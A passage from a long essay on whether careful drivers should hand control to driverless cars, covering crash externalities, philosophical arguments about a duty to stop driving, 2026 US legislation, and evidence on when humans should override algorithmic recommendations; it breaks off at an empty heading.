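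Insurance premiums do some of this, since bad drivers pay more, but premiums depend only weakly on how much people drive. Edlin and Karaca-Mandic report that State Farm, the largest American insurer, gave a 15 per cent discount in most states to people who said they drove under 7,500 miles a year. Yet by their figures, these people drove about 72 per cent less than everyone else.

Anderson and Auffhammer (2011), in *Pounds that Kill*, show how badly liability can fail when a private choice endangers other people. A heavier car protects its occupants but endangers the people it hits. Using police reports from eight states, they estimate that being hit by a car 1,000 pounds heavier raises the probability of a death in the struck car by 47 per cent. NBER's *Vehicle Weight and Automotive Fatalities* puts the baseline at a death in 0.19 per cent of collisions, so the probability rises to about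 0.28 per cent.

Several checks make it unlikely that the explanation is reckless people choosing heavy cars. For example, when two cars of equal weight collided, heavier pairs were no more likely to have a death than lighter pairs. If people in heavy cars tended to have worse crashes, deaths would have been more likely in the heavier pairs.

Buyers of heavy cars don't pay for most of this danger. The law makes a driver liable only if she was negligent, and few drivers could afford to compensate a family for a death anyway. When Anderson and Auffhammer wrote, 44 states set the minimum liability insurance at $25,000 or less per person injured, while the US Department of Transportation valued a life at $5.8 million. A Case B driver's premium doesn't reflect the full harm she might do either, which weakens her financial reason to hand over control.

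Weight also matters when a driverless car is heavier than the car it replaces. If it were 1,000 pounds heavier but had 80 per cent fewer collisions, people in other cars would face 29 per cent of their previous risk of death (0.2 × 1.47). If it had only 10 per cent fewer collisions, their risk would rise by about a third, even though the system crashed less often than the average driver.

### Learning from other people's miles

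Riders might also make the system safer for one another, because their trips expose it to unusual situations that its engineers can learn from. In RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017), Nidhi Kalra and David Groves modelled 500 possible futures. In one, driverless cars go on sale in 2020, when they are 10 per cent safer than the average human driver. They are about 90 per cent safer by 2035, and by 2070 they have saved 1.1 million American lives. In another, regulators hold the cars back until 2040, when they are nearly perfect. People then adopt them faster, but the cars save only 580,000 lives by 2070.

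Releasing the cars early saved more lives over the long term in every future that Kalra and Groves modeled, and over the short term in most of them. But learning seems to explain only part of the difference between releasing the cars early and waiting. Cars released early become nearly perfect in 2035, about five years sooner than the 2040 date if release is delayed, but they also have twenty extra years to replace human drivers.

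RAND discloses that Kalra's spouse was president of a driverless car start-up and says this did not influence the work. Kalra does not recommend releasing driverless cars as soon as they beat the average driver. She thinks a public backlash after a crash could halt the industry and lead to more deaths than waiting would, so the best time to release them is probably when they are somewhere between slightly better than average and nearly perfect.

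*The utilitarian math overwhelming says we should be aggressive in robocar development* takes the argument further with a hypothetical car 80 times deadlier than human drivers, which would kill about 100 people in its first 100 million miles. If those miles led to a much safer car a year sooner, and that car replaced a trillion miles of human driving, the earlier start would save about 10,500 lives. This benefit depends on the dangerous miles bringing the safer car forward. The essay acknowledges that the payoff might never come and that the people killed would include bystanders who hadn't chosen to take part.

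Helping the system learn is a very weak reason for an individual traveler to hand over control. The careful driver's yearly mileage is about 1/22,600 of the distance Waymo's cars have already driven. Nearly all the benefit of whatever the system learned from her trips would go to other people, and she would still benefit from their trips if she switched later. If everyone waited for others to improve the system, it would improve slowly, which is another prisoner's dilemma.

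Crashes could rise for a while if careful drivers were the first to buy automated cars. A careful driver who switched to a car only 10 per cent safer than the average driver would probably put herself and others at more risk. Dangerous drivers would be better early customers, because they would be safer at once and would still provide the miles the system needs to improve.

The case for early release is also less relevant to Waymo than it would have been in 2017, and for now it applies mainly to companies whose systems are much less proven. Shariff and colleagues explain that Kalra and Groves compared releasing cars that were 10 per cent safer with waiting until they were 75 or 90 per cent safer. Waymo's cars are already more than 75 per cent safer on injury crashes in the cities where they drive, but Kalra and Groves modelled deaths, and nobody can yet claim the same improvement there.

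### Sharing the road with people

During a long transition, driverless cars and human drivers will share the road, and the benefit of switching may not grow in proportion to the number of people who switch. Some benefits will arrive only when the car behind is automated too. If the cars behind had prevented all of Waymo's front-to-rear collisions, its injury crash rate would have been about 0.34 per million miles instead of 0.67. This is an upper limit on the gain from replacing the drivers behind, but it means a Waymo passenger could gain a lot from other people's choices.

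Waymo's figures show little sign so far that human drivers are learning to follow these cars more safely. Front-to-rear injury crashes were 44 per cent below the benchmark in an earlier edition and are now 48 per cent below. That change could easily be chance. It could also be the net result of opposite trends, if drivers have got used to the cars while the cars have moved onto busier streets.

A vehicle can also cause crashes that it isn't in. Muehlenbachs, Staubli and Chu find in *The Accident Externality from Trucking* that each extra truck on the road raises the risk of a collision between two cars by more than it raises the risk of a crash involving a truck. They attribute 2 per cent of all collisions between cars to the presence of trucks. Driverless taxis are much smaller and easier to see past, so they may not have the same effect. But Waymo's record leaves out crashes that involved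 no contact with its car, and nobody seems to have done a similar study of streets with many robotaxis. Such a study would test step 3 better than another count of Waymo's own crashes.

Other people may also take advantage of a car they expect to stop. In *Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities* (2018), Adam Millard-Ball analysed this as a game of chicken at the crossing. The pedestrian and the driver each want to go first, but a collision is the worst result for both, especially the pedestrian. She usually waits because the driver might be distracted or stubborn. If she knows the car will always stop, she can step out whenever she likes.

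For the passenger, the main effect would be delay. If twenty people stepped out during a journey and each delayed the taxi by six seconds, she would arrive two minutes late. The delays could grow as driverless cars became common and pedestrians came to rely on them stopping. Someone who still drove herself might get through faster, because pedestrians would have reason to be afraid of her. That would give people a selfish reason to keep driving just when most others had stopped, and the delays would push some average drivers into Case B even if they did not care about control.

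Streets where pedestrians can cross freely might be a large improvement for them, but they could step out in front of a human driver by mistake, or the driver behind a suddenly stopping taxi could fail to stop. Millard-Ball's prediction comes from a model, and the crash record can't test it well while most cars still have human drivers. Waymo's 93 per cent reduction in pedestrian injury crashes does suggest that crossing freely hasn't yet caused many injuries.

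### How far vaccination is a good comparison

Bhargava and Berkey compare driverless cars with vaccines when they discuss legislation, but the comparison also helps explain the individual's choice. A vaccine that blocks transmission protects the person who takes it and the people she would have infected. As more people take it, an unvaccinated person is exposed to fewer infections and has less to gain from taking it herself. Handing over control works the same way when the system can avoid other people's mistakes, so the Case B driver wants to switch when few others have and to drive herself when everyone else has switched.

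One difference is that infections multiply, unlike crashes. If each case of a disease would lead to five more in a population with no immunity, the disease dies out once more than 80 per cent of people are immune, because each case then leads to fewer than one new case on average. The last few unvaccinated people are then almost as safe as everybody else. Driving has no such threshold. The last person still driving would be safe from most other people's mistakes, but she could still crash through her own, and in Case B she would still bear a cost of 4.8. She therefore can't free-ride on other people's choices as completely as an unvaccinated person can.

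Most people are also less likely to infect others after vaccination, whereas some drivers may be more dangerous to others after they hand over control. The closest medical equivalent to the Case A driver is someone already immune from a past infection, for whom the vaccine does little. A blood test can often reveal past infection, but no comparable test shows whether someone drives better than Waymo.

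Driverless cars and vaccines also differ in who bears the side effects. An allergic reaction to a vaccine happens to the person who took it, whereas a driverless car that makes a mistake may hit a cyclist who would never have chosen to ride in one. Bystanders therefore have a stronger interest in the quality of the car's system than in the side effects of somebody else's vaccine.

For the careful driver, the most useful difference from vaccination is that she can decide trip by trip. She can take a taxi only when she is tired or has been drinking, whereas nobody can be vaccinated only for the evenings when they will meet infected people. Suppose that a tenth of the Case B driver's trips account for half of the harm from her mistakes, and that she values control equally on every trip. Handing over those trips would reduce the harm to her by 1.6 and the value she gets from control by only 0.5,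 so she would do it for her own sake. If everyone did the same, each person's total loss would fall from 8 to 5.3, even without counting the system's ability to avoid other people's mistakes. If everyone handed over every trip, it would be 6.6.

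## Is there a duty to hand over, or a right to refuse?

The Case B driver puts other people at more risk by driving than by handing over, and on the simplest assumptions she has no selfish reason to stop. Bhargava and Berkey argue that drivers like her will eventually wrong other people in the same way that drunk drivers do today. The philosopher William Ratoff argued in 2022 that a driver who refuses to hand over violates nobody's rights. They disagree mainly about how large a risk has to be before imposing it wrongs someone, and the answer depends on whether we measure the risk over one trip or over everyone's trips.

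### The argument from drunk driving

Bhargava and Berkey's argument applies only if driverless cars meet four conditions. The cars must be as easy to get as ordinary cars, cost about the same, serve people's purposes about as well, and impose less risk of death and injury on others. Bhargava and Berkey think it reasonably likely that all four will hold one day, but they mostly argue about what would follow if they did:

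1. If two means to an end are equally available, about equally effective and about equally costly, a person must not use the one that puts others at significantly higher risk.
2. Driving puts others at significantly higher risk than riding in a driverless car.
3. A driverless car serves the purposes of car travel at least as well.
4. So, once driverless cars are readily available, driving puts others at significantly higher risk than another means that works about as well.
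5. So, once driverless cars also cost about the same, people must not drive.

Once the four conditions hold, the argument depends on premise 1, which Bhargava and Berkey defend by asking why drunk driving is wrong. Avoiding it is often a nuisance, since someone has to stay sober or the drinker has to wait, but hardly anyone thinks that excuses driving drunk. They conclude that people must choose the less risky means even when it is modestly more burdensome. This principle is slightly stronger than premise 1, so anyone who accepts it must accept premise 1 too. If they are right, a sober driver who ignores a driverless car that is no more burdensome to use is like a drunk driver who ignores a sober friend's offer of a lift. The sober driver may even have less of an excuse, because nobody has to stay sober for her sake.

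The analogy doesn't require the two risks to be equally large. Bhargava and Berkey give no exact threshold, but they think that on any plausible view, even a 5 or 10 per cent increase in the risk of death or serious injury is significant when imposed on a large population. The difference between Waymo's injury-crash rate and that of human drivers is well above that.

But drunk driving may instead be wrong because it exceeds the level of risk that people may impose on each other in ordinary life, which sober driving doesn't. If so, inventing a safer car wouldn't make sober driving wrong, just as inventing a safer ladder doesn't make it wrong to use the old one on a busy pavement. Bhargava and Berkey's argument depends on their own explanation being better than this one, and much of the dispute with Ratoff is about whether it is.

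### How far the duty would reach

Bhargava and Berkey deny that premise 1 forbids most driving today, even though buses are already safer for other road users than cars. They argue that buses are slower, more crowded and less flexible, which makes them a worse means of travel and using them more than a modest burden. They also ask people only to make their trips in a safer way, not to give them up.

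People who enjoy driving would lose something that no driverless car can replace. Bhargava and Berkey consider this loss modest, and point out that nobody accepts the pleasure of drinking as an excuse for drunk driving. Enthusiasts could still use race tracks and private roads. Bhargava and Berkey also accept that driving on public roads purely for pleasure is often wrong already, which many readers will find harder to believe than anything in the original argument.

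Because the principle depends on what a trip would cost a particular person, people can have different duties under it. Bhargava and Berkey say that a 25 per cent higher fare might be a modest extra cost for someone wealthy but not for someone much poorer. A person who already owns an ordinary car may also keep driving it for some time, since replacing it would be expensive. But someone who buys an ordinary car when she should have bought a driverless one can't excuse driving it by saying that it is already paid for.

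Their reply about large SUVs matters most for the careful driver. An SUV endangers other people more than a small car does, but premise 1 doesn't forbid driving one, because switching to a small car would make the driver herself less safe, which is a real sacrifice. For the same reason, someone who would be in more danger in a driverless car has no duty under premise 1 to ride in one. They would, however, condemn driving a Hummer among pedestrians on a road with almost no other vehicles if a smaller car would do, because there the Hummer endangers others and hardly protects its driver.

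### From a duty to a law

Even if driving became morally wrong, a state couldn't reasonably forbid it overnight, because many people couldn't afford to replace their cars. Bhargava and Berkey therefore propose a ban on making and selling new ordinary cars for public roads, perhaps after a period of tax credits for driverless cars, extra taxes on ordinary ones and a government buyback. They also think manufacturers should refuse to fit a manual mode that people would use only for fun.

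They take much of their case for the ban from arguments for compulsory vaccination, which protects people best when nearly everyone takes part. They cite estimates that driverless cars would save 1,100 American lives a year if they made up 10 per cent of vehicles, 9,600 at 50 per cent and 21,700 at 90 per cent. On these figures, each extra percentage point would save about 110 lives a year up to 10 per cent, and about 300 between 50 and 90 per cent.

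Waymo's record suggests the early gains could be larger than this. Its cars already have 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than human drivers, on streets where most other vehicles have human drivers. The New Republic's *Waymos Aren't Going to Solve Traffic Deaths* puts last year's American road deaths at 36,640. If deaths fell as far as injury crashes have, which nobody has yet shown, switching a tenth of all driving would save roughly 3,000 lives a year. Early gains of that size would make the comparison with vaccines less apt, but they wouldn't weaken the case for an individual duty. Bhargava and Berkey themselves say that one person's switch makes the people she meets on the road safer, however many others have switched.

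They also think a ban on ordinary cars would be easier to defend than a vaccine mandate, for two reasons. The first is that a ban doesn't put anything into anyone's body, which seems right. The second is that a vaccine carries a small new risk, whereas a driverless car only reduces a risk people already face. This is less convincing, because a faulty software update or a cyberattack on a fleet is a danger people didn't face when they drove themselves.

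Sparrow and Howard made a shorter version of the argument in 2017. They infer from laws against drunk driving and passive smoking that the public resents risks that aren't needed for the benefits of travel. They also describe how courts might bring about a ban without a politician proposing it. Someone injured by a car that could have been driving itself might sue the driver for driving it manually, or the manufacturer for including a steering wheel. They expect the resulting laws to be fairly mild. Governments might require new cars to have no manual option, or forbid manual driving on public roads in cars that can drive themselves.

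One objection to a duty to hand over control is that the public has never demanded speed limiters, which would also save many lives. One reply is that people see a limiter as a restriction and a driverless car as an improvement, so they will have less sympathy for someone who refuses the car. This may predict public opinion well, but it doesn't explain why refusing the car would be wrong if refusing the limiter is not.

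### Ratoff's right to refuse

Ratoff replies to Sparrow and Howard and to the legal scholar Michael Dorf, who thinks saving many lives would be enough to justify a ban on human driving. Ratoff starts from John Stuart Mill's harm principle, which says that the state may restrict what people do only to prevent harm to others. Because almost anything can upset somebody, including a divorce, he follows philosophers who define "harm" as a violation of someone's rights. He argues that a person who drives herself violates nobody's rights, so the state may not make her stop. He allows that she might still have a moral obligation to use a driverless car, since the law shouldn't prohibit every moral wrong.

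The obvious reply is that she violates other people's right not to face unnecessary risks. Ratoff agrees that people have some such right, since it explains why speeding through a neighbourhood is wrong, but he thinks it covers only significant risks. He might knock someone over when he runs on the pavement instead of on the treadmill in his garage, yet nobody thinks this wrongs the people he passes.

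Ratoff argues that the extra risk from driving is below the threshold by comparing it with the risk from a drive taken purely for pleasure. A drive imposes some risk X on others, and a driverless car imposes a smaller risk Y. Someone who goes for a drive instead of watching television adds X, while someone who drives to work instead of taking a driverless car adds only X − Y. Ratoff thinks the pleasure drive obviously doesn't violate anyone's rights, and if it doesn't, neither does the drive to work.

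He supports this with American figures for 2014, when 32,675 people died over 3,026 billion miles of driving, but he miscalculates the rate as one death per 1.08 million miles instead of one per 93 million. The correct rate is about 1.08 deaths per 100 million miles, which probably explains the mistake. The error makes driving look 86 times deadlier than it is, so correcting it strengthens his argument. At the correct rate, a ten-mile pleasure drive has about a 1 in 9.3 million chance of killing someone, including the driver.

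Bhargava and Berkey can accept the comparison and reject the conclusion, because they think pleasure drives are often wrong. The comparison also has a problem. Ratoff calls a risk unnecessary when some alternative has all the same benefits without it. For someone who loves driving, television doesn't have the benefits of a drive. But for a commuter who doesn't care who drives, a driverless car may have all the benefits of driving to work, so her smaller risk could be unnecessary while the pleasure driver's larger one isn't. Whether a risk wrongs people seems to depend on the reason for taking it as well as its size.

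### One trip or everyone's trips

The same behaviour can look harmless or terrible, depending on how much of it we consider together. A ten-mile trip has a 1 in 9.3 million chance of leading to a death. At the 2014 rate, someone who drives 12,000 miles a year for sixty years has nearly a 1 in 130 chance of being involved in a death, if we assign each death to a single driver. Across all American drivers, there were 32,675 deaths in a year. Ratoff judges the single trip, whereas Bhargava and Berkey's 5 or 10 per cent is a standard for large populations.

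Drunk driving is a hard case for Ratoff. By Levitt and Porter's estimate, a drunk driver is 13 times more likely to cause a fatal crash than a sober one, so being drunk for a ten-mile drive home adds about as much risk as driving 120 miles sober. Ratoff says that even a road trip across the whole country for pleasure wrongs nobody. A 3,000-mile trip adds about as much risk as being drunk for 25 of those drives home. If what matters is how much risk one outing adds, the drunk driver wrongs nobody either.

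He could avoid this by judging risk per mile, so that even a very short drunk drive is wrong. But that standard could permit some speeding. Göran Nilsson's rule of thumb, common in road safety research, is that fatal crashes rise with the fourth power of average speed. If this holds for a single driver, going 19 per cent faster doubles her risk (1.19⁴ ≈ 2). Driving at 83 miles per hour where the limit is 70 would then add only as much risk per mile as a pleasure drive does. By Ratoff's reasoning it would violate no rights, and the state couldn't forbid it. He answers the charge that his argument would rule out speed limits with the example of someone driving at 150 miles per hour, but that example doesn't show that the state could forbid driving at 83.

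Jogging is a problem for Bhargava and Berkey's view. A treadmill poses no risk to passers-by, so any risk from running outside is an infinite percentage increase. They could reply that running outside is better than running in a garage, but they treated giving up the pleasure of driving as a modest sacrifice, so it is hard to see why fresh air should count for more. Their stronger principle also seems to require people to drive more slowly. By the same rule of thumb, going 10 per cent slower would cut fatal crashes by about a third and add only two minutes to a ten-mile trip at 30 miles per hour. They might accept these conclusions, but each one makes it less plausible that their principle is the ordinary idea behind condemning drunk driving.

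If we judge an activity by the total harm everyone does through it, we rightly conclude that jogging is acceptable, since joggers hardly ever kill anybody. But the wrongness of one person's act then depends on how many others do the same. If only one person in the country still drove drunk, he would add almost nothing to the total, but he would still be wronging the people he passed.

I think the answer is that the trouble of avoiding risks adds up over trips just as the risks do. If a million people each accept a tiny risk to others to save a tiny amount of trouble, the ratio of risk to trouble is the same for one person as for all million. Whether we consider one trip or everyone's trips matters only if we ignore risks below some size, or if we add up the risks but not what people would give up to avoid them.

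| | Size of the risk from one outing | 5 or 10 per cent more risk across a population | Risk weighed against what avoiding it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten miles drunk | Allowed, if long pleasure drives are | Wrong | Wrong |
| 83 mph in a 70 zone | Allowed | Wrong | Probably wrong, since it saves little over a minute in ten miles |
| Jogging on the pavement | Allowed | Wrong, unless we add a minimum | Allowed |
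| Driving when a driverless car is available | Allowed | Wrong, if the costs are similar | Depends on the price and on what driving is worth to her |

For the last row, suppose that a driverless car cuts the risk of death by 80 per cent and that preventing a death is worth $13 million, close to the figure American regulators use. The benefit of handing over a ten-mile trip is then about $1.10. Counting injuries might triple it, and roughly half of the benefit goes to other people, so they gain a little under $2. If the driverless car costs the passenger $15 more for the trip, she gives up far more than other people gain. If it costs the same and she doesn't care about driving, their gain seems enough to create a duty to hand over.

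These numbers are rough, and many people think we should give other people's safety more weight than our own convenience. Someone who gives it five times the weight would ask drivers to pay nearly $10 for that trip. Even so, the duty is much weaker than the comparison with drunk driving suggests. By the same method, driving ten miles drunk costs other people about $25 more than driving sober, and drivers can usually avoid it simply by taking a taxi or getting a ride from a friend.

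### Fair exchanges of risk

We can also judge the practice as a whole by whether people get something in return for the risks they bear. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson argued in 2003 that we may expose someone to a risk if doing so is part of a fair social system of risk-taking that works to her advantage. Drivers endanger each other, but each also gets to drive. A pedestrian who has never owned a car bears the risk without that benefit, though she still gains from ambulances, buses and deliveries.

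On this view, a driver's position could worsen without any change in how she drives. In the earlier worked cases, an average driver does as much harm to other people as their mistakes do to her. After everyone else has switched, she does five times as much harm as she suffers. The pedestrian also loses out, because driverless vehicles now bring her deliveries and the remaining human drivers do nothing for her. A roughly fair exchange has become lopsided. It still favours other people if the driver is the one in Case A, who does less harm than she suffers even after the others switch.

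Müller and Gogoll (2020), in *Should Manual Driving be (Eventually) Outlawed?*, also reject the idea that the risks of driving are too small to count. They use a thought experiment about a hand grenade to argue that people don't accept risks like those of traffic without some form of compensation. The argument has some appeal, because few people would accept a neighbour carrying a live grenade around town for enjoyment, even if it was no more likely to kill them than his car. Müller and Gogoll conclude that a ban on manual driving in regular traffic would be justified once driverless cars are significantly safer. They also propose keeping manual driving in some places, because so many people are fond of it.

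In *Will Autonomous Vehicles Eliminate a Right to Drive?*, Kranak (2020) reaches a similar compromise. He first tries to derive a right to drive from less controversial rights, such as freedom of movement, and finds that he can't. One difficulty is that a driverless car lets a person go to the same places. He then considers the consequences of allowing or forbidding driving, and finds that they support a right to drive only on private roads, because of the danger to people who aren't driving and the damage to property.

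The argument that freedom of movement doesn't protect driving, because a driverless car would do as well, applies only where such a car is available. A general ban on human driving would take away the freedom of movement of someone who lives forty miles from the nearest driverless service. A right to drive might therefore last longer in the countryside than in the city.

### Drivers who are safer than the system

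Premise 2 is false for a driver who is safer for other people than the system. Under premise 1, she would even have a duty to keep driving if driving and handing over were about equally burdensome for her. The Case A driver would raise the harm to others by 60 per cent if she handed over, far more than the 5 or 10 per cent that Bhargava and Berkey count as significant.

But hardly anyone can know that she is such a driver. If drivers vary as in the earlier exponential example, the careful driver has only a 23 per cent chance of being better than the system, and her expected crash rate is about four times the system's. If she is better than the system, other people are safer when she drives. Her decision to drive is still hard to justify on the evidence she has, just as a drunk man's decision to drive home is hard to justify even if he happens to drive well.

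A legislator has even less information. Suppose he requires everyone to hand over control but exempts drivers who pass a test. Among 1,000 drivers from the same population, each driving a million miles, about 160 are better than the system. If the test passes 90 per cent of these and wrongly passes 10 per cent of the rest, it exempts 144 of the better drivers and 84 of the others. The 144 better drivers would have about 50 fewer injury crashes in total than if they had handed over, while the other 84 would have about 320 more.

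A real test would be more likely to misjudge fairly good drivers than terrible ones. But even if the 84 drivers had only 1.5 injury crashes each, they would have about 70 more in total than the system, and the exemption would still do more harm than good. So a legislator who cares only about safety might reasonably apply the rule to everyone, including people it makes less safe. Drink-driving limits already apply to everyone, even though a few people could probably drive well enough slightly above them.

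Whether the better drivers have a complaint depends on whether anyone can tell who they are. If nobody can, including the drivers themselves, then each person's risk looks lower under the rule beforehand. This is like Frick's second vaccine, which leaves every child with better prospects. But a driver with good evidence that she is safer than the system is more like the children whom the third vaccine was already known to fail. She could reasonably ask the state to consider her evidence, at least if doing so costs little. Recordings from her car might one day be good enough. Charging drivers for the harm they are likely to do, instead of banning them, would also let her keep driving.

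The conflict is sharper when the system is safer than the average driver but not safer than most drivers. Sparrow and Howard acknowledge that a Kantian might then object to trading the safety of most drivers for benefits to other people. They answer that governments should usually reason as utilitarians, and that waiting until the system matched the best driver would endanger many people to protect a few. But waiting could protect many people too, as it would ninety of the hundred imaginary drivers. Most of those who switched would be accepting more danger for other people's sake.

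Sparrow and Howard also expect this problem to be brief, because a machine that is safer than the average driver should soon be safer than the best one. Waymo's record supports this so far, since a driver would already have to be more than five times safer than average to match it. The record is less reassuring about companies with weaker systems, which might still benefit from a law written with Waymo in mind.

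### Where the law and the public argument stand in late 2026

The prediction that governments will ban human driving is now more than ten years old. Responsible Intelligent Systems' *Should we expect a ban on human drivers?* (2015) quotes Elon Musk as saying "You can't have a person driving a two-ton death machine". There still seems to be no American bill that would require people to hand over control or guarantee their right to drive. Legislators are instead arguing about whether people may hand over control at all.

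The main federal proposal is the SELF DRIVE Act, which a House panel advanced in February 2026. According to Bloomberg Government's *House Panel Moves Bill to Let More Autonomous Vehicles Hit Roads* (2026), it would override state laws on driverless vehicles and let manufacturers leave out the steering wheel. FreightWaves' *2026 AV bill a game changer for heavy trucking* notes that Congress never enacted the 2017 and 2021 versions. Such a law would permit cars that nobody can drive manually, but it would not take away anyone's existing car.

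Other proposals would keep a person in the vehicle. Iowa Public Radio's *Self-driving cars would need a human in the vehicle* (2026) describes a bill that would require a licensed driver in every self-driving commercial vehicle, including taxis. Land Line's *Self-driving trucks roll back into statehouse fights* describes a similar bill in Florida, and bills in Missouri that would instead allow vehicles with nobody in charge and stop cities from banning them. R Street's *Self-Driving Cars Becoming Unstoppable* quotes Senator Josh Hawley as saying that "we ought to ban autonomous vehicles".

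Much of the opposition is about jobs. In *lawmakers want driverless vehicle rules in transportation bill* (2025), an article on Representative Kevin Mullin's website, Hawley says he wants AI to help human drivers without replacing them. Wilkins (2026) reports in *Thousands of Angry Drivers Forced Massachusetts to Abandon Permit for Driverless Cars* that Massachusetts dropped a provision legalising driverless taxis after pressure from a union representing over 70,000 gig workers. Lost wages are a serious cost, but they don't affect whether the careful driver should drive herself, since she isn't paid to drive.

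A New Jersey safety bill would require two kinds of sensor besides cameras. DeMattia's *New Jersey Law Would Outlaw Tesla's Camera-Based Robotaxi Tech* says that companies would also need at least 50,000 crash-free miles of supervised testing. That distance is too short to show much about a car's safety. If only police-reportable crashes count, a car as crash-prone as the human drivers in the insurers' study would have an 82 per cent chance of covering it without one, compared with 94 per cent for a car as good as Waymo's. The supervisor would also prevent some crashes.

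Public debate often moves straight from whether to allow driverless cars to whether to restrict human driving. John Stossel's *The war on self-driving cars will kill people* (Reason, 2026) treats opposition to driverless cars as a threat to life, which is an argument for allowing them. In the comments on The Argument's *Please let the robots have this one*, which also defends Waymo, one reader wanted a law protecting human driving "in perpetuity", including from punitive tolls, before companies put many more driverless cars on the road. Another thought a ban on human driving would eventually be reasonable.

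A third person expected no ban, because insurance for human drivers would become too expensive. Someone answered that insurers charge for the risk a driver poses, which doesn't rise because other cars get safer. That seems right but incomplete. Premiums might even fall if driverless cars prevent some of the crashes that human drivers' mistakes would cause. But they could rise if the safest drivers switched first, because insurers would be left covering a more dangerous group.

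Survey answers suggest that a mandate would be unpopular for now. The essay on *a duty to use autonomous vehicles* cites a British survey in which only 18 per cent of people were comfortable with driverless cars that were as safe as the average driver, while 61 per cent wanted them to be much safer than the safest human driver, or never to cause a serious collision. The second group may want a level of safety that no car can achieve, but a law is harder to enforce when most people resent it.

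Under Bhargava and Berkey's conditions, few Americans have a duty to hand over control in late 2026. Waymo publishes safety results for only five metropolitan areas. Even there, its taxis no longer use freeways, so on many trips they serve people's purposes less well than an ordinary car. *DC Ties Robotaxis to Rideshare Drivers' Right to Organize* (Rogers, 2026) reports that a revised bill in Washington, DC, would cap each company at 200 vehicles and set a deadline for making them wheelchair accessible. A wheelchair user who drives an adapted car can't have a duty to ride in a taxi she can't get into, and a small fleet could leave other people waiting too long for the service to count as equally available.

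No driverless taxi will make the January trip from Grand Rapids to a university campus in Big Rapids, Michigan, an example given by one of The Argument's readers. The duty is clearest today for someone in central San Francisco late at night who is too tired or too drunk to drive safely and has a driverless taxi a few minutes away. She would have had nearly the same duty before Waymo existed, since she could have called an ordinary taxi. The essay on a duty to use autonomous vehicles makes a related point about people whose medical conditions make them dangerous drivers, particularly in rural states without public transport. A driverless car might be their only reasonable way to travel, so they would have the strongest duty to use one and would also gain the most from it.

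## Keeping a hand on the controls: supervision, override and lost skill

So far the careful driver has had to choose between driving and letting the system drive. A third option, which might be better than either, is to let the system drive but keep the power to override any of its decisions. If she used the override only when the system was about to make a mistake, she would get the system's accuracy and keep final control. In practice she will also sometimes override the system when it is right.

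### When an override helps

Suppose a system recommends treatments and is wrong in 5 cases out of 100. A doctor reviews every recommendation and overrides 10 of them. In two she corrects an error, and in four she replaces a right answer with a wrong one. The other four overrides make no difference, perhaps because her treatment works as well as the system's. The total is now 5 − 2 + 4 = 7 errors, so her patients would have done better if she had accepted every recommendation.

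Overriding the system therefore helps only if the person is right more often than the system in the cases where she steps in. Her overall skill at the task doesn't determine this. A doctor who would make 15 errors on her own could still cut the system's errors from 5 to 3 if she overrode it only twice and was right both times.

The condition gets harder to meet as the system improves. In a yes-or-no decision, every override either corrects an error or creates one. If the system is wrong in 5 cases out of 100, it gives 19 right answers for every wrong one, so the doctor must be more than 19 times as likely to overrule a wrong answer as a right one. In the example she overruled 40 per cent of the wrong answers and about 4 per cent of the right ones, a ratio of only 9.5. With a system that was wrong in 20 cases out of 100, the same doctor would reduce the number of errors, because she would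 correct 8 and create about 3. With a system that was wrong once in 1,000 cases, the ratio would have to be above 999.

This arithmetic counts all errors equally, but a patient who fears a missed cancer much more than a needless operation might accept more errors in total.

### The broken leg

In 1954, the psychologist Paul Meehl described the clearest case for an override, which Grove and Meehl (1996) retell in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*. A formula gives a professor an 84 per cent chance of going to the cinema on Friday night. The researcher then learns that the professor broke his thigh bone a few days ago and is in a hip cast. The formula leaves out broken legs because they are too rare to be worth including, but it would be absurd to still believe the 84 per cent figure.

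This override works because anyone can see the cast, and everyone knows that someone wearing one is staying at home. Most reasons for overruling a formula are much weaker. A parole board may feel that a prisoner has changed, but it can't observe the change directly or be sure that it will keep him out of trouble. If the careful driver hears on the radio that a bridge has collapsed, and the car is still heading for it, she has the same kind of reason to override as the broken leg provides. If she only feels that the car is following a lorry too closely, she and the system are judging the same fact, and her judgement isn't obviously the better one.

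Grove and Meehl collected 136 studies that compared expert judgement with a mechanical rule, such as a formula or a table. The experts and the rules predicted the same things about the same people, including diagnoses, bad behaviour on parole and success in training. The rule was clearly more accurate in 64 studies, the two were about equal in another 64, and the experts were more accurate in 8. In most of the studies, the experts had all the information the rule used and more.

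The rules were often very crude. In a study of 3,000 Illinois parolees published in 1928, the sociologist Ernest Burgess simply counted how many of 21 factors were in a prisoner's favour. Three prison psychiatrists were slightly better than the count at predicting which prisoners would succeed on parole but much worse at predicting which would fail, and they left many cases undecided. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000), the full analysis of the 136 studies, put the average advantage of the mechanical rules at about 10 per cent and found that an expert's training and experience made little difference.

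Grove and Meehl infer that experts are usually mistaken when they think they have found a "broken leg", a fact the formula doesn't account for that justifies overriding it. When an expert and a formula agree, they are right equally often. If the expert were right in most of the cases where they disagree, she would be more accurate than the formula overall, and the studies hardly ever found that.

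The arithmetic is sound, but it covers every disagreement, including many that are not deliberate overrides. Experts often depart from a formula because they weigh the same facts inconsistently from one case to the next. A few excellent overrides could be hidden among these mistakes. Grove and Meehl accepted this and said they knew of no study that separated the two kinds of disagreement. They provisionally advised overruling a formula only when the reason is very clear.

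Economists have since studied deliberate overrides in American courts, where judges deciding on bail see an algorithm's recommendation and may reject it. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, found that 90 per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most of these judges' overrides were no better than random. The other 10 per cent beat the algorithm on accuracy and fairness. The data come from one American city and begin in October 2016, according to NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions*. Nobody can observe what a jailed defendant would have done if released, so the researchers had to estimate part of the comparison.

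The successful judges seem to have used relevant information that the algorithm lacked, and to have reacted less to very striking events. Meehl's example of the professor is a good model for what they were doing. Angelova and colleagues call this evidence only suggestive, but it fits the theory well.

So some people should have an override and most should not, at least in that court, but it is hard to tell who should. Grove and Meehl argue that if only one or two clinicians in a hundred beat the formula, a clinician who says the studies don't apply to her needs a track record to show that she is one of them. A hospital could compile such a record by noting every override and its outcome, but this would take a while, because it would need about 200 overrides to have a good chance of telling a doctor who is right 60 per cent of the time from one who is right half the time.

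### Doctors and systems together

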